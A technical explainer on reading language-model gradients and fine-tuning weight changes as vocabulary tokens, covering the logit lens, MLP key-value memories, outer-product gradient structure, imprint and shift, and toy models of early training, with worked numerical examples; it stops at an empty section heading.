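# Reading gradients and fine-tuning weight changes as vocabulary tokens

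## How a vector inside a language model can be read as tokens

Vocabulary projection is a technique for reading the vectors inside a language model as text. A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In its last step, it multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Vocabulary projection multiplies another vector of the same length from inside the model by the same matrix, then lists the tokens with the highest or lowest scores. Researchers first applied this to the vectors a model computes while processing text, then to its weights (the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards), and then to changes in the weights, whether from a single training step or a long course of further training.

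Projecting the whole difference is one approach to model diffing, which means comparing the internals or outputs of two versions of a model to find out what changed. Similarly, a programmer reviews a new software release by looking at the lines that differ.

### Tokens, matrices and the residual stream

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its smallest version represents each token by a vector of 768 numbers, a length called the model's width and usually written $d$. The embedding matrix holds one such vector per token, so a prompt of five tokens enters the model as five vectors. At the output, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ has $d$ rows and one column per token. A token's score is the dot product of the model's last vector with that token's column,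 computed by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. GPT-2 uses the same token vectors for embedding and unembedding.

Between the two ends lies a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

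$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) centers its account of the architecture on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. At a given position, the attention block also reads the vectors at earlier positions. Vocabulary projection is plausible because the layers add to the residual stream. If the final vector is the sum of everything the blocks have added, the final scores are also a sum, and each block's direct contribution is its output times $W_U$. A block's output also affects the scores indirectly, through the later layers that read it, and a projection leaves out those effects.

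### The logit lens

The best-known vocabulary projection is the logit lens ("logit" is the usual word for a raw token score). It treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the last:

$$\text{LL}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{ln}_f(x)\,W_U\big)$$

Here $\text{ln}_f$ is the model's final layer normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard scale. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. It doesn't change their order, so it isn't needed to find the highest-scoring tokens.

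Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, *Paris*, *Rome* and *tea*, and a width of two. The columns of $W_U$ are (2, 0) for *Paris*, (1, 1) for *Rome* and (−1, 1) for *tea*. If an intermediate vector is (1, 0.5) after normalisation, it scores 2 on *Paris*, 1.5 on *Rome* and −0.5 on *tea*, which softmax converts to about 59, 36 and 5 per cent. We would read this vector as pointing towards cities, and towards Paris in particular. Flipping its sign to (−1, −0.5) reverses the order, so *tea* comes first. The sign matters for training updates because the informative token can be at the very bottom of a list of fifty thousand.

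Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, credit the method to a pseudonymous 2020 blog post, which applied GPT-2's output matrix to its intermediate vectors. Recognisable guesses at the next token often appeared well before the last layer, though the earliest layers could look like nonsense. The method assumes that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as the final one, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name as its main limitation in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods. They also say that vocabulary projection takes little compute but gives only correlational evidence, because a component can score highly on a token without being necessary for anything the model does. They would use it to form hypotheses, then confirm those with experiments that intervene on the model.

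### The MLP as keys and values

Weights are a less obvious thing to project than hidden vectors, and the case for doing so rests on the structure of the MLP. It has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(x\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The sum runs over the MLP's neurons (3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2). Each neuron $i$ has one column $k_i$ of the first matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, and one row $v_i$ of the second, $W_{\text{out}}$, both of length $d$. The dot product of $k_i$ with the residual stream determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the neuron then adds $v_i$, scaled by that strength, to the stream. The columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ are therefore the MLP's read side, and the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ are its write side. Many newer models have a third matrix, a gate, which also multiplies the residual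 stream, so they have two read-side matrices instead of one.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the MLP works as a memory, with the $k_i$ as keys that detect patterns in the input and the $v_i$ as values that encode what tends to follow. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text openings that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to passages ending in the word "substitutes". The researchers then multiplied each value by the output matrix and checked whether its top token matched the next word in the key's strongest example. It almost never did in the first ten layers, but from layer 11 upwards the match rate climbed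 to 3.5 per cent, against 0.0004 per cent for a random guess.

In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used a less strict test than predicting one exact word. Annotators read the thirty top tokens of each sampled value vector and marked any common theme. The top tokens of one GPT-2 vector included *drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi*. The annotators linked 37 per cent of GPT-2's top tokens to a concept. They also linked 16 per cent of the top tokens of random vectors with the same mean and spread, so people who look for themes in token lists will find some even in noise.

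The same paper splits a neuron's effect on a token into a fixed score (the dot product of $v_i$ with the token's vector) and a coefficient that depends on the input. Projecting the weights gives only the fixed score, so it shows which tokens a neuron promotes when it fires, but not when or whether it fires.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to all the model's weights, including those on the read side. They reasoned that if the residual stream is readable as tokens, then a key, which the model compares with the stream, should be readable as the tokens it responds to. The algebra strictly requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but they found that the exact inverse gave poor top-token lists, so they multiplied by the embedding matrix itself. Read-side lists therefore rest on an approximation that write-side lists do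 not need. Dar and colleagues also projected the weight changes made by fine-tuning. Katz and colleagues (2024) projected gradients, to their knowledge for the first time. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same key-value formula. (A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden vector as a few active features out of a very large set.)

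### What a training step does

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A loss then measures the prediction error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the target token. If the target in the three-token example is *Rome*, at 36 per cent, the loss is about 1.02. At 90 per cent, it would be 0.11.

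Next comes the backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers by the chain rule of calculus. At each layer and token position it produces a backward vector, the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output. From these it computes, for every single weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. For one weight matrix $W$ these numbers form a matrix of the same shape, the gradient $G$. The update moves against it:

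$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,G$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight whose gradient is 0.2 falls by 0.002.

Fine-tuning repeats such steps on a model that has already finished its general training, usually with narrower material: medical questions, say, or examples of polite refusals. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives the weight difference,

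$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

so a weight that went from 0.500 to 0.503 contributes 0.003.

### Rank, singular vectors and LoRA

A weight difference for one MLP matrix in the smallest GPT-2 has about 2.4 million entries, and nobody can read that many token lists. How far one can compress it depends on its rank, the number of independent directions it contains. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 2 & 4\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 3\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

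The left matrix has rank one because its second row is twice its first. Multiplying the column (1, 2) by the row (1, 2) gives all four of its entries. The right matrix has rank two. A rank-one change to a weight matrix responds to one direction in the input and changes the output along one direction, so there are only two directions to inspect.

For matrices of higher rank there is a standard way of finding the directions that matter most. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into paired input and output directions, the singular vectors, each pair with a strength:

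$$\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, a_j^{\top} b_j$$

An input along $a_j$ comes out along $b_j$, multiplied by $\sigma_j$. In the right-hand matrix, the stronger pair sends (1, 0) to 3 times (0, 1), and the weaker pair sends (0, 1) to (1, 0). Dropping the weaker pair leaves the best rank-one approximation of the matrix. Only directions of length $d$ can be projected onto the vocabulary, which means the input directions for a change to $W_{\text{in}}$ and the output directions for a change to $W_{\text{out}}$. Flipping the signs of both vectors in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign is arbitrary and both ends of the token list need to be read.

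Some fine-tuning methods fix the rank in advance. The most common is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to save memory. It freezes the base weights and learns the difference as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, whose inner dimension $r$ caps the rank. They write the input on the right, so $A$ is the read side and $B$ is the write side. In GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288, they found that an $r$ of one or two could suffice. A square matrix of that width has 151 million entries, and a LoRA of rank two trains 49,152 numbers instead.

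In most measurements, the weight differences produced by ordinary fine-tuning are not low-rank. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) subtracted base weights from two released instruction-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, and found full or nearly full rank in every matrix except Gemma's token embeddings, where the rank was 97 out of 2,048. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tracked a model through further training on code. At the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the differences already had ranks 10 to 100 times those typical of LoRA, and the ranks grew with more data.

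A high rank does not necessarily mean that the model has learned many separate things. The same paper points out that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of singular values. The result is also different when the training material is a single fact. *Behemoth* (2026) fully fine-tuned a small model of width 256 on one edit and found that fewer than 40 directions captured 95 per cent of the change.

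LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the strongest singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly changed the existing vectors, while LoRA introduced strong new ones unlike any in the base model. In the reinforcement-learning runs of *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning and left the embedding and unembedding matrices unchanged. Full fine-tuning changed both, so anyone projecting its weight difference has to choose between the unembedding matrices from before and after training, which differ slightly.

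### A gradient and a weight difference as objects to project

The gradient of a single prompt is easier to read as tokens than a fine-tuning weight change. It is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token position, and Katz and colleagues prove that its rank is therefore at most ten for a ten-token prompt. Anyone who computes the gradient also knows the prompt, the target and the vectors that make up each term, and can project those vectors directly.

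A weight difference comes with none of this. Only $\Delta W$ remains after training, and it is the sum of perhaps thousands of steps, each computed from different texts and slightly different starting weights. These steps can reinforce or cancel one another. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale every entry of the gradient by that entry's recent history, so even one step is no longer a plain multiple of the gradient and need not keep its low rank. The singular vectors of $\Delta W$ are a mathematically convenient set of directions that are always at right angles to one another, but the directions learned in training need not be. If fine-tuning taught a model two things that change the weights in overlapping directions with similar strength, the top singular vector will probably blend both, and so will its token list.

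## Derivation: what a gradient step writes into the weights

A training step changes each weight matrix by a sum of terms, one for each token of the prompt. Each term combines a vector from the forward pass with a vector from the backward pass. These are the two vectors to project onto the vocabulary, and the pass a vector comes from determines whether to read the top or bottom of its token list.

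### One outer product per token

Take one weight matrix $W$ at one token position, with input $x$ and output $z = xW$. Raise a single weight $W_{ab}$ by a tiny amount $\epsilon$. Output number $b$ rises by $\epsilon x_a$, and the other outputs stay as they were. The backward vector $\delta$ contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each output, so the loss changes by $\epsilon x_a \delta_b$. The gradient entry for that weight is therefore $x_a \delta_b$, and the whole gradient is

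$$G = x^{\top}\delta$$

This is an outer product: a column times a row, with every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. If $x = (2, 1)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1, 0)$, then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2 & 0\\ 0.5 & -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is a multiple of $\delta$ and each column is a multiple of $x$, so the rank is one.

The model uses the same $W$ at every position in the prompt. A change to $W$ affects all $n$ positions at once, and the effects on the loss add up:

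$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\top}\delta_i$$

Katz and colleagues prove as a lemma that a sum of $n$ rank-one matrices has rank at most $n$. The rank is lower if the inputs or the backward vectors are linearly dependent, for example because one of them is zero. Repeating a word in the prompt does not lower the rank, because the model also encodes position, so the two inputs differ. When Katz and colleagues measured the rank, it almost always equaled the prompt length.

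The formula also leaves far fewer vectors to read. In the smallest GPT-2, the gradient of one MLP consists of 6,144 vectors of length 768, one for each key and each value. With a ten-token prompt, all of them are weighted sums of only twenty vectors of that length $d$. The gradients for the keys, in $W_{\text{in}}$, are sums of the ten inputs $x_i$ from the residual stream, and those for the values, in $W_{\text{out}}$, are sums of the ten backward vectors $\delta_i$. The weights in these sums are the entries of the other vector in each pair, which is $\delta_i$ for $W_{\text{in}}$ and $x_i$ for $W_{\text{out}}$. That vector has one entry per neuron, so it is the wrong length to project onto the vocabulary.

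### Why the last MLP layer has rank one

Katz and colleagues train the model on prompts such as *Lionel Messi plays for* and compute the loss only on the token it predicts after the last word. With this loss, the gradient in the last MLP layer has rank one, however long the prompt is.

The reason is that an earlier position can affect the final prediction only through attention. In the last layer of GPT-2, the attention block runs before the MLP. Whatever the MLP then computes at the position of *Messi* has no attention block left to carry it to the position of *for*. Changing that output changes nothing the loss depends on, so its backward vector is zero. The same holds for every position but the last, and only one term of the sum remains:

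$$G = x_n^{\top}\delta_n$$

One layer further down, the MLP's outputs at earlier positions still feed into the final attention block, so their backward vectors are generally nonzero. The result also holds only when the loss scores a single prediction. Ordinary language-model training scores a prediction at every position, so every position contributes a term in the last layer too.

### The first backward vector

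The backward pass begins at the token scores. Let $s_k$ be the score of token $k$, $p_k$ its probability after softmax, and $t$ the target. The loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = -s_t + \log\sum_k e^{s_k}$$

and its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=t]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. A wrong token with probability 0.2 gets a coefficient of 0.2, since raising its score would raise the loss. A target with probability 0.1 gets −0.9. The coefficients always sum to zero, and all of them shrink as the model becomes confident in the target.

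The next step back is through the unembedding matrix. The score of token $k$ is the dot product of the model's last vector $h$ with that token's column, which I will write $u_k$. By the chain rule,

$$\delta_h = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=t]\big)\,u_k = \Big(\sum_k p_k u_k\Big) - u_t$$

*From Projection to Prediction* (2025), a paper on computing this loss without storing all the scores in memory, independently derives the same formula. The form on the right is easier to remember. It is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the target's unembedding vector.

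So the first backward vector is already a combination of token vectors, which is a better reason for projecting it than its having the right length. In GPT-2, it compresses 50,257 coefficients into as few as 768 numbers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured a loss of 95 to 99 per cent of the coefficients' norm, but *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) did not establish that this loss harms training.

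The residual stream passes the first backward vector down to every layer. Because each block adds its output to the stream, the derivative on the near side of the block equals the derivative on the far side plus a correction:

$$\delta_{\text{before}} = \delta_{\text{after}} + \delta_{\text{after}}\,J$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of the block's own derivatives. At each layer, the backward vector at the last position is the first backward vector plus the corrections that the blocks above have added. If those corrections are small or point the same way as the first vector, the target can still be read from the backward vector many layers down.

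This argument covers only the last position. At earlier positions the backward vector starts at zero, and everything it contains in lower layers has come back through attention, which multiplies it by attention's weight matrices. The algebra doesn't guarantee that the result still resembles the target's token vector, so this has to be measured.

### Why the target is at the bottom of the list

To project $\delta_h$, take its dot product with every token's vector. Token $j$ gets the score

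$$u_j \cdot \delta_h = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=t]\big)\,(u_j \cdot u_k)$$

Suppose first that all the token vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Then every product $u_j \cdot u_k$ with $j \neq k$ is zero, so each token's score is proportional to its own coefficient. The target comes last because it is the only token with a negative score, and the token the model previously favoured comes first.

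The update subtracts the gradient, so it moves $h$ against $\delta_h$, which raises the scores of the tokens at the bottom of the list and lowers those at the top. The tokens a step promotes are therefore the lowest in the projection of the backward vector, or the highest if its sign is flipped before projecting. Katz and colleagues keep the original sign and show the least probable token where a normal logit-lens table would show the most probable.

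Real token vectors cannot all be perpendicular, because there are 50,257 of them in only 768 dimensions. An invented model with three tokens and a width of two shows the consequence. Its input is *Lionel Messi plays for*, and the training target is *Paris*. The vector for *Madrid* points partly in the same direction as each of the other two.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Probability | Coefficient | Score in the projection |
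|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Barcelona* | (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| *Madrid* | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| *Paris* | (0, 1) | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.74 |

The backward vector is

$$0.7\,(1, 0) + 0.2\,(0.6, 0.8) - 0.9\,(0, 1) = (0.82, -0.74)$$

and its dot products with the three token vectors give the last column. *Paris* is at the bottom, as expected. But *Madrid* also has a negative score, although its coefficient is positive. Lowering *Madrid*'s score would reduce the loss, and yet the step raises it, because the vector for *Madrid* resembles the vector for *Paris*.

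The effect on the probabilities is larger than the −0.10 suggests. Subtracting the whole backward vector from $h$ lowers *Barcelona* from 70 to 42 per cent, and raises *Paris* from 10 to 28 and *Madrid* from 20 to 30. Some of *Madrid*'s gain is its share of what *Barcelona* loses. But if the three vectors had unit length and were at right angles (which requires a width of at least three), the same step would raise *Madrid* only to about 22 per cent, so most of the gain is due to the resemblance.

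A token may appear near the target in a token list because the training text promotes it, or only because its vector resembles the target's. If the list from a single step towards *Paris* also contains *France* and *Macron*, that is not evidence that the step taught the model anything about Macron.

The target doesn't always have the lowest score, either. Katz and colleagues *expect* it to, assuming that the token vectors have similar lengths and the coefficients are independent, but a single long vector can change the order. If we change *Madrid* to (0, 2), which points the same way as *Paris* and is twice as long, and keep the probabilities the same, the backward vector becomes (0.7, −0.5). The scores are then 0.7 for *Barcelona*, −1.0 for *Madrid* and −0.5 for *Paris*. *Madrid* now has the lowest score, and the step raises its score by twice as much as the target's.

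Some evidence from a large model suggests that the sign usually survives. Godey and Artzi took the coefficients for Llama-3.1-70B and kept only the part that gets through the unembedding matrix. The observed token's coefficient was still negative, and the next five to ten coefficients were much smaller but still correlated with the originals. Their calculation is close to a vocabulary projection but not quite the same, because projecting $\delta_h$ also multiplies each surviving direction by how strongly the unembedding matrix weights it.

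### Imprint and shift

The same algebra gives the effect of one step on an MLP. Write $a_j = f(x \cdot k_j)$ for how strongly neuron $j$ fires on input $x$, and $\delta$ for the backward vector at the MLP's output. The neuron adds $a_j v_j$ to the residual stream, so by the chain rule the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's input, which I will call its error, is

$$e_j = f'(x \cdot k_j)\,(v_j \cdot \delta)$$

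The error is negative when $v_j$ already points against the backward vector, and so roughly towards the target, provided the neuron's response slopes upwards. A step with learning rate $\eta$ makes two changes:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \eta\,e_j\,x, \qquad v_j \leftarrow v_j - \eta\,a_j\,\delta$$

A gradient step adds the same input $x$ to every key, scaled by that neuron's error, and the same backward vector to every value, scaled by how strongly the neuron fired.

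Now run the same input through the updated first matrix. Neuron $j$ receives

$$x \cdot (k_j - \eta\,e_j\,x) = x \cdot k_j - \eta\,\lVert x\rVert^2 e_j$$

The squared length $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is positive, so the sign of the change depends only on the error. The imprint is therefore an increase in the input to neurons with a negative error and a decrease in the input to neurons with a positive error. In GPT-2 medium, the input at the word *for* in the Messi prompt has a length of about 6.6 at layer 14, so its squared length is about 44. With a learning rate of 0.01, an error of −0.1 would raise the neuron's input by about 0.04.

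A larger input normally makes a neuron fire more strongly, but GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2, rises only above an input of roughly −0.75. Below that, its output falls slightly as the input rises.

For the second matrix, hold the firing strengths fixed and rerun the layer with the new values. The output changes by

$$\sum_j a_j\,(-\eta\,a_j\,\delta) = -\eta\,\lVert a\rVert^2\,\delta$$

In the shift, the layer's output moves directly against the backward vector $\delta$, whatever the signs of the individual activations $a_j$. Suppose the MLP in the three-token model has two neurons, which fire at 2 and −0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first neuron's value changes by −0.2 times $\delta$, and the second neuron's by +0.01 times $\delta$. The second neuron multiplies its value by −0.1, so its change also moves the output against $\delta$. Together the two changes shift the output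 by about −0.4 times $\delta$, which raises the score of *Paris* by 0.30 and that of *Madrid* by 0.04, and lowers that of *Barcelona* by 0.33.

Because of these signs, projecting the changed values one neuron at a time is a confusing way to read an update. Some neurons gain *Paris* and others lose it, even though both changes push the output in the same direction. Projecting $\delta$ itself avoids the problem.

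The proof changes one matrix at a time, but a real step changes both. To first order the imprint also moves the layer's output, by

$$-\eta\,\lVert x\rVert^2 \sum_j f'(x \cdot k_j)^2\,(v_j \cdot \delta)\,v_j$$

The dot product of this change with $\delta$ is never positive, so the imprint also opposes the backward vector. But it can only change how much each existing value contributes. If no neuron's value resembles *Paris*, the imprint cannot add it, whereas the shift adds the new direction to the values themselves.

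Both changes also affect inputs outside the training step. For another input $x'$ with firing strengths $a'$, the neuron's input changes by $-\eta\,e_j\,(x' \cdot x)$ and the output shifts by $-\eta\,(a' \cdot a)\,\delta$. A paraphrase of the prompt, whose vectors should be close to the original's, gets most of the effect. An unrelated prompt gets some of it, in proportion to how much the two inputs have in common. In this sense, the read side of an update lists the tokens that the change responds to.

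It also exposes a simplification in the proof. When a prompt has several tokens, each key's update is a sum over all positions, so rerunning the first position introduces a product $x_1 \cdot x_m$ for every other position $m$. Katz and colleagues keep only each position's own term. Their result is exact for a single position and a good approximation when one position dominates the gradient. It could fail when two positions have similar inputs and opposite errors, because their contributions would partly cancel.

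### What the derivation leaves out

Katz and colleagues drop layer normalisation, dropout, positional embeddings and biases from the theory to keep it short. Some of these are easy to put back. For example, the gradient of a bias on the MLP's output is the backward vector $\delta$, so a step changes that bias by $-\eta\,\delta$. Because the bias is added whatever the input is, this change pushes the output towards the target for every input, including those unrelated to the prompt.

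Normalisation has a more interesting effect. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, work it out for a simple version that rescales a vector $v$ to length one. If $\delta$ is the backward vector after the normalisation, the one before it is

$$\frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert}\Big(\delta - \frac{(\delta \cdot v)\,v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\Big)$$

The second term removes the part of $\delta$ that points along $v$. Changing a vector along its own direction only changes its length, and the normalisation undoes that. The gradient through the normalisation therefore contains some of the model's current hidden vector, with its sign reversed, alongside the token vectors. The amount depends on how closely $\delta$ and $v$ are aligned.

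Imprint and shift describes only the MLP. The outer-product lemma also holds for attention's matrices, since they too multiply an input by weights, but Katz and colleagues do not analyse what a gradient step does to those matrices and allow that attention may also store information. The lemma also holds for the third matrix of a gated MLP, but the two-matrix proof does not cover it.

They also keep the token vectors constant. Full fine-tuning can change these too. By the formula in *From Projection to Prediction*, one step moves each token's unembedding vector by

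$$-\eta\,\big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=t]\big)\,h$$

so the target's vector moves towards the model's last vector $h$ and the other tokens' vectors move away from it. That makes the target more likely without any change to an MLP. Finally, the theory describes one step of plain gradient descent on one prompt, without Adam's rescaling or the many steps of a real fine-tune.

### The first step of a model trained from scratch

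Some theoretical work analyzes what gradient steps write into the weights of an untrained model. In this setting, the inputs and predictions are simple enough that one can track the weights themselves, sometimes for more than one step.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, consider a single matrix $W$ between fixed input embeddings and fixed unembedding vectors. The model sees a token $z$ with embedding $e_z$ and predicts the next one. Averaged over all the training text, and written with inputs as rows, the gradient is

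$$G = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\hat{p}(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\,e_z^{\top} u_k\Big]$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model's prediction and $p$ the true frequency with which $k$ follows $z$. This is the outer-product formula again, with the first backward vector on the right. Because the average runs over many texts, the target's 1 has become a frequency. Repeated steps then leave $W$ as a multiple of its starting value plus a weighted sum of pairs $e_i^{\top}u_j$. In effect it is a table of token pairs, stored as vectors.

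To read an entry back, we project $W$ from both sides. The result, $e_i\,W\,u_j^{\top}$, is close to the weight of the pair $(i, j)$ as long as different embeddings barely overlap. Random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have dot products of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 at a width of 768. Trained embeddings overlap more when their tokens have related meanings, as in the *Madrid* example, so this approximation is less justified in a trained model.

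The gradient is zero wherever the model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model already predicts text well, training on new data will therefore mainly write into the weights how that data differs from the model's predictions. This is encouraging for anyone trying to find out what a fine-tune changed, although the result is for one matrix with fixed embeddings.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a transformer with several attention layers whose matrices are all trained together. It approximates each weight matrix by its leading term, the largest part when the learning rate is small and training has just begun.

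Their first step is easy to follow. All weights start at zero, so the attention layers add nothing, and the output matrix sees only the current token. Every score is zero as well, which makes the prediction uniform: each of the $|V|$ tokens has probability $1/|V|$. The step therefore writes, for each current token $i$ and next token $j$, the learning rate times

$$\bar{B}_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

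Here $P(i)$ is how often token $i$ occurs and $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows it. The second term makes each row sum to zero. Suppose the vocabulary is *red*, *ball* and *truck*. If *red* makes up 20 per cent of the text, and is followed by *ball* three times out of four and by *truck* once, the row for *red* is 0.083 for *ball*, −0.017 for *truck* and −0.067 for *red* itself. *Truck* gets a negative entry even though it sometimes follows *red*, because its probability of 1/4 is below the 1/3 that a uniform guess assigns to each token.

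The other matrices stay at zero in this first step because their gradients are multiplied by weights that are still zero. The value matrices, which determine what attention copies, begin to change on the second step. They combine the same next-token table with a table of which tokens tend to occur earlier in the text. The matrices that determine which positions attention copies from begin to change on the third step.

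The assumptions are strong. Each token has a one-hot vector (a single 1 in its own slot), so every matrix has one row and one column per vocabulary token. Each weight therefore already corresponds to a pair of tokens, and no projection is needed. The model has no MLPs or layer normalisation. Training uses the whole dataset at every step, and the starting weights are zero or tiny.

To test the theory, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this type on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English, using batches instead of the whole dataset and a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the predicted and the learned matrices (1 means the same direction) never fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs, or about 3,200 steps. The theorem's stated condition guarantees the approximation for only about five steps at these settings. At a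 learning rate ten times higher, the similarities were still above 0.7 after 100 epochs, and the loss had dropped from 8.00 to 5.35.

They also removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the model trained at the higher rate, which had a loss of 5.35. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, worse than at the start of training. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.2 and 6.5, and removing it from an attention matrix barely changed the loss. So the model's predictions depended mostly on the next-token table, though the model had not yet learned much.

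The evidence from an ordinary language model is less direct. Pythia-1.4B has MLPs and dense embeddings, so the researchers could not compare its weights with the tables directly. Instead, they fed it one token at a time and compared patterns of similarity between tokens. The match was very strong early in training and then declined, first in the earlier layers. This suggests that real models start from next-token and context statistics, but it is little evidence of what a gradient step writes at the end of training, where fine-tuning begins.

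Im and colleagues also do not track how embeddings develop, but Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) do in *Context Staircase*. They start all weights very small and find that a token's embedding first reflects which targets tend to accompany that token, and later reflects statistics that involve the surrounding tokens. In their equations, the terms for richer context multiply more embeddings together, and the product of several tiny vectors is negligible until the vectors have grown.

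### A step that writes an attribute minus its subject

In Im and colleagues' analysis, a gradient step writes into the weights the tokens that follow the input. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to explain why language models develop a direction in their hidden vectors that separates true statements from false ones. Their toy model keeps a normalisation layer, and its second gradient step gives a different result.

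Each text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in *France, Paris, Churchill, British*. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The model's one layer averages over all the tokens so far, multiplies the average by a single trainable matrix $W$ and adds the result to the current token's vector. The model then normalises the sum and computes the scores from it.

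The model starts with $W$ at zero and trains to predict the first attribute. Because $W$ is zero, the model's vector is initially just the subject's embedding $e_x$. The unembedding vector $u_{g(x)}$ of the correct attribute is at right angles to $e_x$, so the normalisation removes nothing. Apart from small terms, the first step makes $W$ map each subject to its attribute.

On the second step the model's vector is $e_x + u_{g(x)}$. The direction that raises the attribute's score is $u_{g(x)}$, but now it overlaps with the current vector, and the normalisation removes the overlap:

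$$u_{g(x)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(e_x + u_{g(x)}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u_{g(x)} - e_x\big)$$

The step reads the subject and writes the attribute minus the subject. The explanation is that the vector has a fixed length after normalisation, so the attribute can take up more of it only if the subject takes up less. At the learning rate in the proof, this step adds about 0.35 times $u_{g(x)} - e_x$. (The paper then carries the subject forward with a coefficient of one, which does not seem to follow from its own gradient, but the sign is the same.)

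A third step uses a different loss, for predicting the second attribute from the three tokens before it. This step adds the reverse mapping to $W$, from an attribute to its subject minus the attribute. $W$'s outputs for the subject and the attribute now partly cancel for a true pair but not for a false one, so the resulting vector is longer for a false pair. Dividing by that length makes the model more confident after a true statement than after a false one, and makes the two cases linearly separable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalisation, the cases would not be linearly separable at the attribute token.

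The proof assumes frozen one-hot embeddings in a space with enough dimensions for all of them, uniform attention and no positional embeddings. It also assumes a very large learning rate, equal to the number of subjects divided by $\rho$, or 25 with twenty subjects and $\rho = 0.8$. The order of the steps is fixed, with two on one loss and then one on another. In an actual training run with twenty subjects, a learning rate of 1 and positional embeddings, the same parts of $W$ appeared, with the link from subject to attribute first and the link from attribute back to subject last.

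Ravfogel and colleagues regard the toy model as a proof of concept and think real language models are unlikely to use the same mechanism. If something similar does happen in a full-sized model, the bottom of a write-side list could contain the subject of the fact as well as the old answer, at least where the model uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. Someone who read only the promoted tokens would miss the subject.

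They checked whether the pattern survives with dense embeddings by multiplying the trained weights by the token vectors on both sides, following Dar and colleagues. With frozen random embeddings, the table of token pairs looked much like the one-hot version. When they trained the embeddings as well, the pattern partly disappeared, and results varied more from run to run. The embeddings had learned some of the facts, so projecting the weights alone could no longer recover everything the model had stored.

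## Inspection: gradients of single facts read as tokens

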